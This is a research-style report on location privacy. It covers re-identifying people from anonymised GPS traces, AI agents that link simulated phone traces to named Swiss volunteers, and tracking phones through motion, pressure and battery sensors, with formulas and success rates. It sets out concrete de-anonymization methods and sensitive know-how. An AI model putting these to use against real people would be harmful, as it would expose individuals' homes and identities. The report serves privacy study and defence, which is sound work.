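If some patterns are more common in some cities than in others, the summary can shift the probability of each city, but only to the extent that P(s | c) differs between cities. Those differences come from the populations, such as how much the residents of each city walk. No software can extract more information about the city from the summary than these differences provide, so any further information must come from something else in the file.

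The assumption that patterns are equal across cities seems roughly right for the shape of a single day. Schneider, Belik and colleagues found in *Unravelling daily human mobility motifs* that 17 daily trip networks cover up to 90% of people in surveys and phone data from different countries. People use only four of the more than one million possible networks with six places, and MIT News reports that the same few networks cover 90% of commuters in both Paris and Chicago. *Characterizing People's Daily Activity Patterns in the Urban Environment* (2020), based on Twitter posts, found that 16 networks make up 83% of the total in Chicago and 85% in Greater Boston. The shares of networks with a given number of places were also similar between cities, except in survey data from Paris. It is an open question whether graphs built from a year of movement differ more between cities. Manousakas and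 colleagues could not check because their data contained no geography.

#### A worked example with steps

Step counts differ between cities. Althoff, Ivanovic and colleagues (2025, *Countrywide natural experiment links built environment to physical activity*) followed 5,424 users of a step-counting app who moved between US cities. The 178 who moved to New York from much less walkable places went from 5,600 steps a day to 7,000, and daily steps fell by the same amount for people who moved the other way. The average person in the study took 5,574 steps a day, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3,055.

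Suppose that residents' step counts differ between cities by as much as these movers' counts changed. Residents' average daily steps would then follow a bell curve with a spread of 3,055, centred on 7,000 in New York and on 5,600 in a less walkable city. Suppose also that an app user has 90 daily totals that average 7,000, and that one in a trillion people with this average would produce exactly this sequence of totals, wherever they live.

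| | New York | Less walkable city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of residents averaging within 50 steps of 7,000 | 1.31% | 1.18% |
| Chance of this exact sequence, given the average | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| Chance of the sequence in this city | 1.31 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The sequence is almost certainly unique among 8 billion people, but it is only 1.11 times as likely in New York as in the other city. If 10% of the app's users live in New York and the rest live in less walkable cities, the sequence raises the probability that the user lives in New York from 10% to 11%.

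A longer record would make the sequence rarer but wouldn't change this result much, because 90 days already show the person's average fairly well, and only the average bears on the city. An unusual average helps more. For example, an average of 12,000 steps a day is 2.4 times as common in New York as elsewhere, which raises the probability that the user lives there from 10% to about 21%.

New York is also an extreme case. Daily steps rose by about 17 for each point on a 100-point walkability scale, and more than half of all the moves were between cities within 16 points of each other. For two equally likely cities 16 points apart, the best possible guess from someone's average daily steps would be right about 52% of the time. Althoff and colleagues identified users' cities from weather updates, which the app added to each user's feed according to the nearest phone antenna, rather than from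 steps.

### When a movement summary does depend on the city

Averages become more informative when an attacker knows something else about the person. Pintér and Felde describe a study by Xu and colleagues in which wealthier phone users tended to travel shorter distances in Singapore but longer ones in Boston. A small radius of gyration alone may be weak evidence of which of the two cities someone lives in, but if the attacker also knows that the person is rich, it favours Singapore.

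The assumption of equal patterns fails for data that keep the relative positions of many people, like the Japanese dataset from the previous section. When Mishra and colleagues divided its map into 25 blocks, ranked them by density, and compared the ranking with public population figures, the correlation for Nagoya was close to 1. A radius of gyration reduces one person's share of such a layout to a single number, which loses almost all of the geography.

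Dates can also link a movement summary to a place, even when the summary contains no locations. Sun and colleagues found that time at home rose in all five of their countries when the national lockdowns began. If a dated file showed a sudden rise that coincided with one country's lockdown, that country would be more likely. This could indicate a country or region, but identifying a city would require a more local event.

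Uniqueness matters if an attacker also holds earlier data from the same person, labelled with their city, because the attacker can match the new file to the old one and copy its city label. Suppose the attacker has 1,500 older movement graphs labelled with cities, the person's true city is home to 10% of the others, and the attacker uses the rank-based rule described above. For the median person, the probability of the true city rises from 10% to only 10.2%. For someone whose own older graph ranks first, it rises to about 21%. Raw wrist recordings would probably work much better, because people can be recognised more reliably by gait than by a graph of their places. The inferred city would be wrong if the person had moved to another city since the older recording.

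## How often can a location trace be tied to a named person?

Unicity is the upper limit on how often an attack could succeed. Most real attempts to link traces to people have fallen far short of that limit, although AI agents have recently come closer.

### From a parked car to the phone book

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) tried to identify drivers by name from their coordinates. GPS receivers on the dashboards of 172 drivers' cars logged a position about every six seconds while the car was moving. The recordings covered at least two weeks, not the two months that Primault and colleagues give.

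The software guessed where each driver lived and then looked up that spot in an online phone book. Krumm tried four rules for guessing the home. The most accurate one took the median location of the car's last stop before 3 a.m. each day. Its guess was within 61 metres of the true home for half the drivers. A more elaborate rule, which learned the hours when people tend to be at home, typically missed by 2.4 km.

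An error of 61 metres can easily span several houses. A mapping service turned the best rule's guesses into the right street address for only 22 of the 172 drivers (13%). The phone book then gave the right name for eight drivers. Two of the other rules each led to nine correct names.

The phone book limited the attack. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, only 33% were listed under the right name. Another 43% had no entry, 13% were in buildings with several homes, and 11% were listed under somebody else's name. Even if the attack had located every home correctly, it would have named only about 57 people, and it actually named about one in six of those.

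### Two records of the same week

An attacker can also compare an anonymous trace with data from a service that can identify its users. *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested this in Shanghai with data in which the correct matches were known. The data included one week of traces from 2,161,500 customers of a phone company, along with positions that 56,683 of the same people had sent to the social network Weibo and another 45,790 had sent to the review service Dianping. A correct match tied a trace only to an account, but the company running the service could usually name the account's owner.

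Five random points singled out over 75% of the phone traces. The researchers then ran seven published attacks, each of which ranked the phone traces by how well they fitted a person's Weibo positions. An attack scored 1 if it ranked the right trace first, and the score fell in equal steps to zero for lower ranks. The best attack's average score peaked at about 20%. Since every correct first place scored 1, that attack ranked the right trace first for at most about one person in five.

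Part of the shortfall came from two records of the same person disagreeing. More than 37% of the Weibo positions were over 2 km from where the phone network placed the same person in the same hour. Only 30% fell in the same hour as the matching phone record. Wang and colleagues suggest several causes:

- Apps reuse old satellite fixes to save battery.
- Phones lose the satellite signal underground but can still reach an antenna.
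- Antennas are far apart in some districts.
- Some people check in at places they aren't visiting, to earn badges or compete with friends.

The data were also sparse. The average Weibo user left 4.2 records in the week, at 1.7 different places. The average phone trace had 62 records over 168 hours, so most hours had no record.

The researchers built a new attack that tolerates these errors. For each Weibo position, it asks how likely the position would be if a given phone trace belonged to the same person:

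p(S(t) | L) = Σ π(d) × N(S(t); L(t − d), σ)

Here S(t) is the Weibo position in hour t, and L(t − d) is the phone's position d hours earlier. π(d) is the share of app positions that are d hours out of date. N is a bell curve that falls as the distance between the two positions grows, at a rate set by σ. The sum covers every delay the attack allows.

Suppose 30% of app positions are an hour old, the rest are current, and σ is 500 metres. Weibo places Ana at the harbour at 14:00. Her phone was 500 metres from that spot at 13:00 but 5 km away at 14:00, while Ben's phone was 2 km away in both hours. An attack that requires a match in the same square kilometre and the same hour rejects both traces, but the formula gives Ana's trace a score about 540 times higher than Ben's.

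For hours without a phone record, the attack fills in the person's usual places, with some weight on places popular with everyone. The strongest version also learns whether people tend to produce records in both sources at the same hours. Its score reached 41% for people with more than ten Weibo records and 77% for those seen at about ten different places, though few people left that much data. Allowing for errors in time helped more than allowing for errors in place, probably because people stay within a limited area, while an app's position can be many hours old.

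These tests favoured the attacker in two ways. Everyone in the Weibo set was certain to be in the phone data, and the positions came from inside the app, which normally only Weibo can see. An outsider would have to rely on public check-ins, and only 503 of the matched users posted any that week. The gap persisted when *Anonymization and De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to nine existing attacks.

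#### What more weeks of data would do

Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017), in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, used one week of records from 2.8 million phone users and 3.3 million public transport cards in Singapore. Their method counts how often a card and a phone appear near each other within a few minutes, and discards the pair after a single contradiction, such as the card entering a station while the phone is across the city. They didn't know which card belonged to which phone, so they calculated an expected success rate instead of measuring one.

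The match succeeds if no stranger's phone coincides with the card as often as its owner's phone does. As with unicity, the chance of success depends on q, the probability that a random stranger's phone coincides that often. Among 2.84 million phones, the chance is about 6% if q is one in a million and about 75% if q is one in ten million. Every extra coincidence with the owner's phone lowers q, so a few more weeks of data can make the attack much more likely to succeed. After one week, the estimated success rate was 8.1% across all users and 16.8% for people who make three or four trips a day. After four weeks, it was over 55% for people who make three or four trips a day.

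Kondor and colleagues expect a trained method to beat these figures, because theirs was deliberately simple. But their calculation assumes that a person's two records never contradict each other. In the Shanghai data they often did, so a rule that discards a pair after one contradiction would have discarded many correct matches. Contradictions are probably rarer in Singapore, where the position of each station or stop is known exactly.

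### Bigger crowds and rarer places

As the number of candidates grows, some matching attacks lose accuracy much faster than others. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fitted a two-parameter curve to 476 sets of measured success rates from demographic data, phone records, faces and other sources. One parameter describes how much information the attacker has on average, and the other describes how unevenly that information is spread across people. In their example, a method that identifies 99% of people from 100 candidates and 80% from 1,000 would identify only about 21% from 10,000.

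Forecasts of an attack's success in a crowd ten times larger than the one tested were typically off by about 4 percentage points for attacks that use a few exact points, and by about 10 for attacks that use machine learning on approximate data. Small tests can therefore mislead. Primault and colleagues describe an attack by Gambs and colleagues that recognised up to 45% of people from how they moved between their usual places, but we can't tell from that rate alone how well the attack would work in a file of millions. Attacks on location data may lose less accuracy with scale than attacks on most other data, since the accuracy of the machine-learning attack in *Expanding the attack surface* fell only slowly as its location dataset grew.

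Removing user identifiers from a set of GPS trips still leaves a significant risk of re-identification. People who often go to places that few others visit tend to be more exposed than others in the same file, and shortening the trips may not protect them.

### AI agents and 43 volunteers

Thees, Müller and Templ (June 2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, used Krumm's approach of going from coordinates to names, but with AI agents, which are language models that can search the web, read what they find and decide what to look up next. In the study, 43 people in Switzerland agreed to be targets and gave their home and work addresses. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone positions around the two addresses, adding measurement errors, gaps and invented leisure stops. They modelled the errors and gaps on a real data broker's file, but didn't try to identify anyone in it.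 They withheld the simulated traces, the code and the prompts to prevent misuse.

The agents inferred home and work from the hours a phone spent in each place, then worked out the addresses. They checked an official register to see whether the home was a single house or a block of flats, because an address in a large block points to too many people. They then searched public directories, company websites and social media for a resident whose job fitted the workplace. A run stopped when the evidence became too weak.

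The researchers also searched for each volunteer themselves. They judged that public sources were enough to name 25 of them, and to narrow another two down to a household.

| What public sources allowed | Agents gave a name | Agents gave a household | Agents gave neither | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A name | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Only a household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

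The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 volunteers (42%), or 72% of the 25 who could be named. Of the 19 names they gave, 18 were right (95%). The 95% may matter most to an attacker, who has no correct answers to check against. The sample is small, and the volunteers weren't chosen at random. Even if they had been, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 57% for the first figure and from 75% to 99% for the 95%.

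Most of the errors were missed identifications. In two of the seven misses, the agents found the right household, which revealed at least the person's surname. In two others they had the right name but rejected it, because they couldn't confirm the workplace or because the home seemed to be in a building with several flats. An attacker who accepted weaker evidence would therefore have had at least 20 correct names, but probably more wrong ones too.

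The one wrong name came from linking a person to the wrong home address, and one wrong household came from an incorrect house number. Mistakes like these could attribute a stranger's movements to an innocent person.

#### Cost and scale

Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes, or about $5.35 per correct name. Thees and colleagues mention a broker's file, described by journalists, that covered 12 million US phones. Running the agents on all of them at $2.24 each would cost about $27 million, so the attack is cheap against a thousand chosen people but still expensive against a whole country. Directory websites might also block so many searches.

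Adding more traces to the file wouldn't make anyone in it safer from this attack, because the agents search among the people who live at one address, not among the traces in the file.

### How much of the gain comes from the agents?

Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but the 5% is a share of all the drivers, while the 72% counts only people whom the available sources could identify. The agents did much better on either measure. They named 42% of everyone, compared with 5% for Krumm's software, and 72% of the identifiable people, compared with about 16%.

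Some of the difference probably comes from the data. Krumm used real recordings from cars, which people sometimes park in a garage or some distance from home. The simulated positions clustered around the volunteers' true addresses and included a workplace the agents could use to check a name. The volunteers also left more information online. Of the 43 volunteers, 19 were in a public residential register, 33 were named on company websites, and 32 had a LinkedIn profile. How much the agents added is unknown without a test of simpler software on the same traces.

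Krumm's attack also ran automatically, so a lack of labour can't explain its low rate. But its software could do only one fixed lookup. Agents can try several sources, compare a name with a workplace and abandon a weak lead, which used to take a human investigator. This could make such attacks much more common, although the Swiss researchers didn't time any human investigators and so couldn't measure the time saved.

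*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) compared agents with an older, standard matching method on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. In the setting with the least information per person, agents recovered 79.2% of identities and the older method recovered 56.0%. In a second experiment, the researchers gave an agent search histories that AOL had released in 2006, excluding those in which people plainly identified themselves. The agent tied ten histories to specific people, and the researchers confirmed each one by hand. This shows that such attacks can work on real records, but not how often they succeed.

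No replication of the Swiss experiment appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest later work, *AgentDoxx* (2026), tests agents with web search on anonymised text. The Swiss team ran each case only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. Their agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. A newer model might find more people, or its safety filters might block the task more often. Real traces could be harder to link to a person because the positions are noisier, or easier because they include leisure stops, which an attacker could compare with club membership lists.

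### Why precise coordinates matter

The agents needed positions accurate enough to pick out a building. When Krumm rounded the drivers' positions to a 5 km grid, none of the four rules led to a correct home address. Deleting the points around each home stopped the attack completely only once the deleted circle had a radius of 2 km.

Agents in the Swiss experiment started from locations and looked for names, so the experiment didn't test whether they can infer a watch user's city from step counts or sleep times. The skill most likely to carry over is finding reference data during an attack. If a file contains place-dependent signals such as altitude, an agent could look up tables that the underlying model never memorised.

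## How do motion and pressure sensors track a person without GPS?

The AI agents in the Swiss experiment started with position data, but security researchers have been recovering routes without it since at least 2012. They compare a phone's acceleration, rotation, compass heading, air pressure or battery use with a map or with earlier recordings from the same roads.

### Turns and climbs in an invented town

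In an invented town, four streets cross four avenues, and all of them end at the outermost crossings. The table gives the altitude of each crossing in metres.

| | First Avenue | Second Avenue | Third Avenue | Fourth Avenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Street | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Upper Street | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Lower Street | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| South Street | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

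A phone in a car records a right turn, a left turn one block later, and another right turn a block after that. Each turn rules out some of the routes the car could have taken.

| Reading | Routes that still fit |
| --- | --- |
| The car turns right | 36 |
| It was heading north before the turn | 9 |
| It turns left one block later | 6 |
| It climbed 10 metres between those turns | 2 |
| It turns right after another block, at the same altitude | 1 |

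The remaining route begins with a turn at Upper Street and Second Avenue. In a flat town, four routes would still fit after all three turns, because the blocks of a regular grid look alike.

Identifying one route out of 36 takes about 5.2 bits of information. If the car could have been in any of 1,000 such towns, the search would need about 10 more bits, which a longer drive might supply. Route matching could therefore find a city in principle, but researchers have nearly always loaded the map of the right city before starting the search.

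### Recording the roads in advance

An early attack, *ACComplice* (Han, Owusu and colleagues, 2012), relied mainly on the accelerometer, which senses a car speeding up, braking and cornering. It needed training data from several trips along each possible route. It was tested on only two drives, according to the review of earlier work in *PinMe* (Mosenia, Dai and colleagues, 2018). Without a known starting point, the software returned two clusters of five possible starting points, and the true one was in one of the clusters. Given the starting point, it found 18 of 23 stretches of road on one drive and 9 of 12 on the other. Mosenia and colleagues tried to rebuild the attack, but the accelerometer readings were so noisy that their results were much weaker.

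Battery use depends on location too. A phone can draw 50% more power where the signal is weak than where it is strong, because its radio works harder. Antennas and buildings don't move, so the same drive produces a similar curve of power use several days later.

In *PowerSpy* (2015), Michalevsky, Schulman and colleagues recorded such curves and compared new drives with them. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one recording in time to fit another as closely as possible, so that a slow drive can match a fast one on the same road. With 29 known routes and one earlier recording of each, the software picked the right route 40% of the time, against 3% for guessing. With eight routes and ten recordings of each, it was right 85% of the time, against 13%.

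In a harder test, the researchers recorded separate stretches of road instead of whole routes. They covered all 35 stretches between 13 crossings in the centre of Haifa, Israel, with an average length of about 400 metres. The software then had to work out the routes of about 200 trips, each three to seven stretches long, given the crossing where each trip began.

| Phone | Exact route found | Final stretch found |
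| --- | --- | --- |
| Nexus 4, few apps running | 45% | 80% |
| Nexus 4, many apps running | 15% | 72% |
| Nexus 5 | 20% | 55% |
| HTC Desire | 17% | 65% |
| Random route, depending on phone | 3–5% | 20–33% |

The 45% that later papers quote is therefore the best of four results, from a phone of the same model as the one that made the recordings. It also counts a trip as solved if either of two guesses was right. With one guess, the best result was 38%.

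This attack can't locate a phone that stays still, because it relies on changes in power use along a route. Michalevsky and colleagues suggest that a popular app could collect power curves for much of the world's road network. An attacker would then not need to know the phone's district beforehand, but the researchers didn't test whether the curves remain distinctive on that scale.

#### One metro line

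Metro trains are easier to match than cars because they run on fixed tracks and stop at every station. Hua, Shen and Zhong (2015), in *We Can Track You If You Take the Metro*, had eight volunteers carry phones on Line 2 in Nanjing, China. They collected data from 40 trips, each covering ten intervals between neighbouring stations. They trained the software on 39 trips and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each trip.

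The software identified a single interval correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the interval's bends and length. But the intervals of a trip must follow one another on the map, so if the readings suggest intervals 3, 9 and 5, at least one is wrong. The software therefore chose the unbroken sequence that best fit all the readings. This raised accuracy to about 80% for trips of three intervals and over 94% for trips of seven.

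Some of that rise comes from longer trips having fewer possible answers. Ten intervals allow 16 trips of three intervals, counting both directions, but only eight trips of seven. Random guessing would therefore be right about 6% of the time for the shorter trips and 13% for the longer ones.

Recording every interval of a large network is a lot of work, so Hua and colleagues also tried a version that starts from labelled recordings of only two distinctive intervals. Once the software recognises one of these in a passenger's data, it uses the map to label the intervals before and after it, and those become new training examples. Accuracy was over 59% for three intervals and over 88% for seven. Both versions can only return stations on the line they have learned, so they would name stations in Nanjing even for a ride in Madrid.

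#### Recognising a type of place

Another way to avoid recording every place is to learn what places of the same type have in common. *MarcoPolo* (Perez, Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2026) used the magnetometer, the sensor behind a phone's compass. Steel structures and passing trains distort the Earth's magnetic field, so a station may produce different patterns from a coffee shop or a park. The researchers recorded ten minutes of readings on each of five phones at 110 places in one metropolitan area, covering ten types such as gyms, bridges and laundromats.

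The software named the right type of place for about 40% of recordings from places it hadn't seen, and did about as well with unfamiliar phones. Guessing among ten types would be right 10% of the time, so the software did about four times as well as chance. However, the paper's abstract describes 66 places of six types, in which case guessing would be right 17% of the time and the software did about 2.4 times as well.

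The software was right every time when it had been trained on data from the same phone in the same place. That test is weak evidence because the researchers cut each ten-minute recording into one-minute pieces and used some for training and others for testing. The software may only have matched pieces of the same recording.

Knowing that someone is in a laundromat gives an attacker private information but doesn't reveal the city, since every large city has laundromats. The software works in new places because it relies on features that many places share, and those features do little to distinguish one city from another.

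### Using only a street map

Narain, Vo-Huu and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring User Routes and Locations using Zero-Permission Mobile Sensors*, did without recordings of the roads. They relied mainly on the gyroscope, which measures rotation and so shows how sharply a car turns. Their software treats a city as a network of road segments and gives each possible route a penalty for every turn:

penalty = 2.5 × error in angle + 0.1 × error in travel time + 2.5 × error in the road's curve

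Suppose the phone measures a turn of 80°. A crossing where the map shows an 85° turn adds 12.5 to a route's angle penalty, and one with a 110° turn adds 75. The route with the lowest total penalty ranks first. Large mismatches, such as a road heading east when the compass shows north, eliminate a route immediately.

The method follows from Bayes' rule. If every route is equally likely beforehand and the gyroscope's errors follow a bell curve, the most probable route is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors in angle. The researchers added up the errors without squaring them so that one bad reading wouldn't dominate the total.

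The researchers simulated 2,000 drives in each of 11 cities at each of four noise levels. With typical noise, the ten best guesses included the true route more than half the time in every city except Atlanta, Berlin and Manhattan. The method did badly in Manhattan, even though it had the smallest road network, because its long, straight, parallel streets resemble the flat grid in the invented town. Routes were easiest to identify in Concord, a small Massachusetts town with winding roads.

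Four drivers then covered about 980 km in Boston and nearby Waltham. The ten best guesses included the true route for 30% of drives in Boston and 60% in Waltham. The top guess was exactly right for 13% of drives in Boston and 38% in Waltham. Waltham has less traffic, and its map has 3,366 road segments compared with Boston's 8,010.

The attacker had to know roughly where the victim lived or drove, though not where a drive started. Narain and colleagues note that an app could get the city from the phone's internet address, and that a powerful attacker could search several areas in parallel. They didn't report trying it. Their 11 maps together contain about 72,000 road segments, nine times as many as Boston's, so a search of all of them would need about three more bits of information than a search of Boston and would probably find fewer exact routes. It might still name the right city quite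 often, since any route in that city would give the right answer, but the published results don't show whether it would.

An attacker with less informative data may need to know more beforehand. The method in *Transforming Speed Sequences into Road Rays on the Map with Elastic Pathing* reconstructs a driver's route using only speed data, but it needs the starting location.

Software can also recognise a route without locating it. Nawaz and Mascolo (2014), in *Mining Users' Significant Driving Routes with Low-power Sensors*, used the gyroscope and accelerometer to find a driver's repeated journeys. According to Narain and colleagues, the software correctly sorted 43 test drives in two cities into eight routes. It could match Tuesday's drive to Monday's route, but it couldn't identify the city without a map. Step counts and movement graphs have the same limitation.

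### PinMe and the claim of no prior knowledge

Mosenia and colleagues designed their software, PinMe, to work without recordings or knowledge of the victim. It compares a phone's air pressure, compass heading, acceleration, time zone and network status with public maps, weather reports and timetables.

PinMe first looks up the city from the internet address the phone had when it was last on Wi-Fi, because an address from a mobile network usually doesn't reveal it. It then loads the city's maps and weather reports. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the person, but the software needs the city before it can follow a drive. *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016) doesn't count an attack as a side-channel attack if it reads directly available information, such as the network names that phones broadcast. By that standard, only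 the later steps of PinMe use a side channel.

PinMe next divides the recording into driving, walking, train journeys and flights. It did this correctly for all 405 recordings in the main test. For a drive, it starts by treating every crossing in the city as a possible first turn. At each turn, it discards crossings whose angles or altitude don't match the readings, which reduces the possible crossings from thousands to a few within the first few turns.

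#### From air pressure to altitude

Air pressure falls with height, but it also changes with the weather. PinMe corrects for this by comparing the phone's pressure reading with one from a weather station of known altitude:

H = H_s + (T ÷ C) × ln(P_s ÷ P)

H is the phone's altitude, H_s the station's altitude, P and P_s the pressures at the phone and the station, and T the temperature in kelvin. C depends slightly on humidity and is about 0.034 kelvin per metre. Mosenia and colleagues invert the pressure ratio, which gives the right sign only if C is negative. Suppose the station is at 60 metres and reads 1,010 hectopascals (hPa), the phone reads 1,007 hPa, and the air is at 15°C, or 288 kelvin. The phone is then about 25 metres above the station, at an altitude of about 85 metres.

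To estimate altitude from a phone's pressure sensor, an attacker needs a reference reading from a nearby weather station, because weather also changes the pressure. According to *A report on personally identifiable sensor data from smartphone devices* (Fanourakis, 2020), pressure in Geneva changes by about 0.115 hPa per metre of altitude, while rapidly changing weather can shift it by up to 3 hPa in an hour, as much as a climb of 26 metres. If the attacker used a station in another region where the weather had lowered the pressure by 10 hPa, the estimate would be off by about 87 metres, the full difference between the lowest and highest points in Geneva.

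So the formula gives a precise altitude only to someone who already knows roughly where the phone is. Climbs between turns a few minutes apart, as in the invented town, can be measured without a weather station because the weather barely changes in that time, but tracking the phone still requires a map to compare them with.

#### Drives, walks and trains

The researchers tested PinMe on 271 drives: 105 in Princeton (population about 12,000), 111 in Trenton (about 84,000) and 55 in Philadelphia (about 1.5 million). For every drive length they tested, the estimated position was off by less than 1.5% of the distance driven on average, or less than 75 metres on a 5 km drive. Longer drives generally had smaller percentage errors because they contained more turns. One reading every ten seconds was enough, but with less than one every 50 seconds, the software missed the turns and became much less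 accurate.

Walks were much harder. In 100 walks in Princeton, the software needed over 2,500 steps to find a unique path when it searched the whole map. One reason is that it allows step lengths from 0.4 to 1.2 metres, so 500 steps could cover anywhere from 200 to 600 metres, which matches many blocks. The researchers got errors below 2.5% of the distance walked only by limiting the search to an area of 300 by 300 metres around the place where the person's previous activity, such as a drive, had ended.

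The watch user may walk far more than 2,500 steps a day, but this method needs the number of steps between turns and the direction of each stretch, which a daily total doesn't include.

For train journeys, the software compares the times between stops with the timetables of the city's stations. It identified all 30 journeys, but they covered only three routes, all ending in New York.

In a final test, three people carried phones through an ordinary day, two in Princeton and one in Baltimore. PinMe's estimated paths closely followed GPS, apart from four small mismatches. In two of these, the participants confirmed that PinMe was right. PinMe may still fail where streets are flat and parallel, as in parts of Manhattan, or where a new road is missing from the map.

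#### Flights are the exception

PinMe doesn't need to know the city in advance to track a flight. It compares the recording with a database of the altitudes, coordinates and time zones of 9,541 airports worldwide. Identifying one of these airports takes about 13 bits of information, and a flight provides several clues: the time zone and altitude at each end, the duration, and the times of take-off and landing.

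Suppose one airport in ten shares the phone's time zone at departure, and one in 20 of those lies within a few metres of the measured altitude. About 48 airports would then match. If the same is true for arrival, about 2,300 pairs remain. Flight duration rules out pairs that are too close together or too far apart, and timetables rule out those with no flight at that hour.

Calculating the altitude at the destination requires a weather report from a city the attacker hasn't identified yet, but software could in principle test each airport against its own weather report.

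PinMe correctly identified both airports for all four flights in the test. Each flight connected Dallas with Philadelphia, New York or College Station, Texas. The estimated altitudes were off by 2.3 metres on average. The researchers also simulated 1,000 random routes, half with a known departure airport and half with an unknown one. They left out timetables and added errors of up to 10% in duration and 5 metres in altitude. In most cases, the software's three best guesses included the right answer.

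Four real flights are too few to estimate a success rate, and the simulations tested only error sizes the researchers chose. But PinMe can identify the city from a flight even if the person hides their internet address, then use that city as the starting point for tracking a drive home.

### What each attack needed to start with

Most of these studies take the city as given. Only the flight method inferred it from sensor readings, using worldwide reference data.

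| Attack and main signal | Required starting knowledge | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACComplice (acceleration) | Training drives on the possible routes; the starting point, to recover the route | Possible starting points, or part of a route |
| PowerSpy (battery use) | Recordings of the roads in one district and the starting crossing | Route and final stretch of road |
| Metro attack (acceleration) | Labelled recordings from the same line | Stations where the ride began and ended |
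| MarcoPolo (magnetic field) | Recordings from other places of the same types | Type of place, in no particular city |
| Gyroscope attack in Boston and Waltham (rotation) | Rough area and its street map | Ranked list of routes |
| PinMe on the ground (pressure, heading, acceleration) | City, taken from the last Wi-Fi address, with its maps, weather and timetables | Route |
| PinMe in the air (pressure, time zone, flight times) | Worldwide airport list, timetables and weather reports | Departure and arrival airports |

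## Which incidental signals can reveal a city?

PinMe could follow a drive only after looking up the phone's internet address to find out which city's map to search. Devices produce several other signals that vary with location, even though nobody means to record a location with them. Some narrow a device's location to a few kilometres, while others barely distinguish one country from another.

### Internet addresses

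Every website or app that a device contacts receives an internet address, either the device's own or that of a relay. Networks are assigned addresses in blocks, and companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo publish databases that give one location for each block. Laouar and colleagues point out that people can't opt out of these lookups without giving up network access. When a website sends an address to a lookup company's online service, the company learns that someone using that address visited the site.

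*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four such databases on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using volunteers' measuring devices and schools with known coordinates. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines, such as home broadband, and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, depending on the database. All four databases put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country, so a mobile address is a good guide to the country but not to the city.

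The lookups also worked much better in some parts of the world than in others.

| Region | Share of lookups more than 100 km off, across the four databases |
| --- | --- |
| Europe | 9–20% |
| Americas | 8–22% |
| Oceania | 43–46% |
| Asia | 53–61% |
| Africa | 66–72% |

Mobile operators route many customers through shared equipment, so one block of IP addresses can serve phones across a region. About 70% of the mobile blocks in the study covered places more than 100 km apart. An attacker also can't easily tell which lookups are accurate, because 51% of the true positions lay outside the accuracy radius that MaxMind publishes with each location.

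The gap between fixed and mobile networks may be partly due to regional differences, because most of the mobile measurements came from schools in poorer countries, where the databases do worse anyway. On the other hand, the researchers dropped any address that appeared at more than one school, which probably removed many of the widely shared addresses that are hardest to place.

A VPN sends a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so an IP lookup returns the server's location, which may not even be in the country the VPN company advertises. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of how the choice of VPN distorts web measurements, found that 48 of 221 servers in one experiment and 15 of 118 in another were outside the advertised country. In 12 of the 14 countries it covered, all the servers were in a single city, so everyone who chose the same one of those countries would seem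 to live in the same city.

### Time zones and clock changes

A time zone usually narrows a person's location to a broad region. A zone one hour wide covers about 1,700 km at the equator and about 1,100 km at 50° north, although real zones follow borders. Central European Time stretches from western Spain to eastern Poland, while Nepal is the only country that uses an offset of 5 hours 45 minutes. Many devices store the zone under a name such as "Europe/Lisbon" or "America/Denver", but people use the same setting far beyond the named city.

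The dates of clock changes narrow the zone further. In 2026, most of the United States moved its clocks forward on 8 March, and the European Union followed on 29 March. Phoenix doesn't change its clocks, so a phone that switches from seven to six hours behind Universal Time on 8 March is more likely to be in Denver than in Phoenix.

A file that gives times only in local time can still show a clock change if it also records durations. Suppose the watch user goes to bed at 23:00 and gets up at 7:00 on the night the clocks go forward. Those times are eight hours apart, but the watch records seven hours in bed. The date of this mismatch shows which set of clock-change rules the person lives under.

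If a file records times in Universal Time without giving the local time zone, the daily rhythm of activity can reveal the zone. Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, tested this on 1,134 Reddit communities about particular places, using only the number of comments per hour. Their simplest rule assumes that a community is quietest at 4:00 local time, so if the quietest hour is 10:00 Universal Time, the rule places the community six hours behind Universal Time. On average, this rule was right to within an hour, and the best method to within half an hour. Less than a month of activity was enough to reach nearly the same accuracy.

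But a community averages the habits of many people. The rule would place a night-shift nurse who is least active at 13:00 local time nine time zones from home. Della Negra and colleagues note that methods for locating single users combine posting times with text and social contacts, probably because one person's activity is too sparse and irregular. Ninety nights of sleep records are more regular than comment times, but healthy people's bedtimes easily differ by two hours, equivalent to 30° of longitude.

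### Daylight

Biologists have located animals by daylight for decades, because many birds are too small to carry a GPS tag and its battery. A light-logging tag records brightness along with the time, and software then estimates sunrise and sunset. The midpoint between them, solar noon, gives the longitude, and the length of the day gives the latitude:

longitude = (12:00 − solar noon in Universal Time) × 15° per hour

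cos(7.5° × D) = −tan φ × tan δ

Positive longitudes are east. D is the length of the day in hours, φ is the latitude, and δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator, which is 23.4° on 21 June. The formulas leave out the bending of light by the atmosphere and small variations in the time of solar noon, which standard tables can correct.

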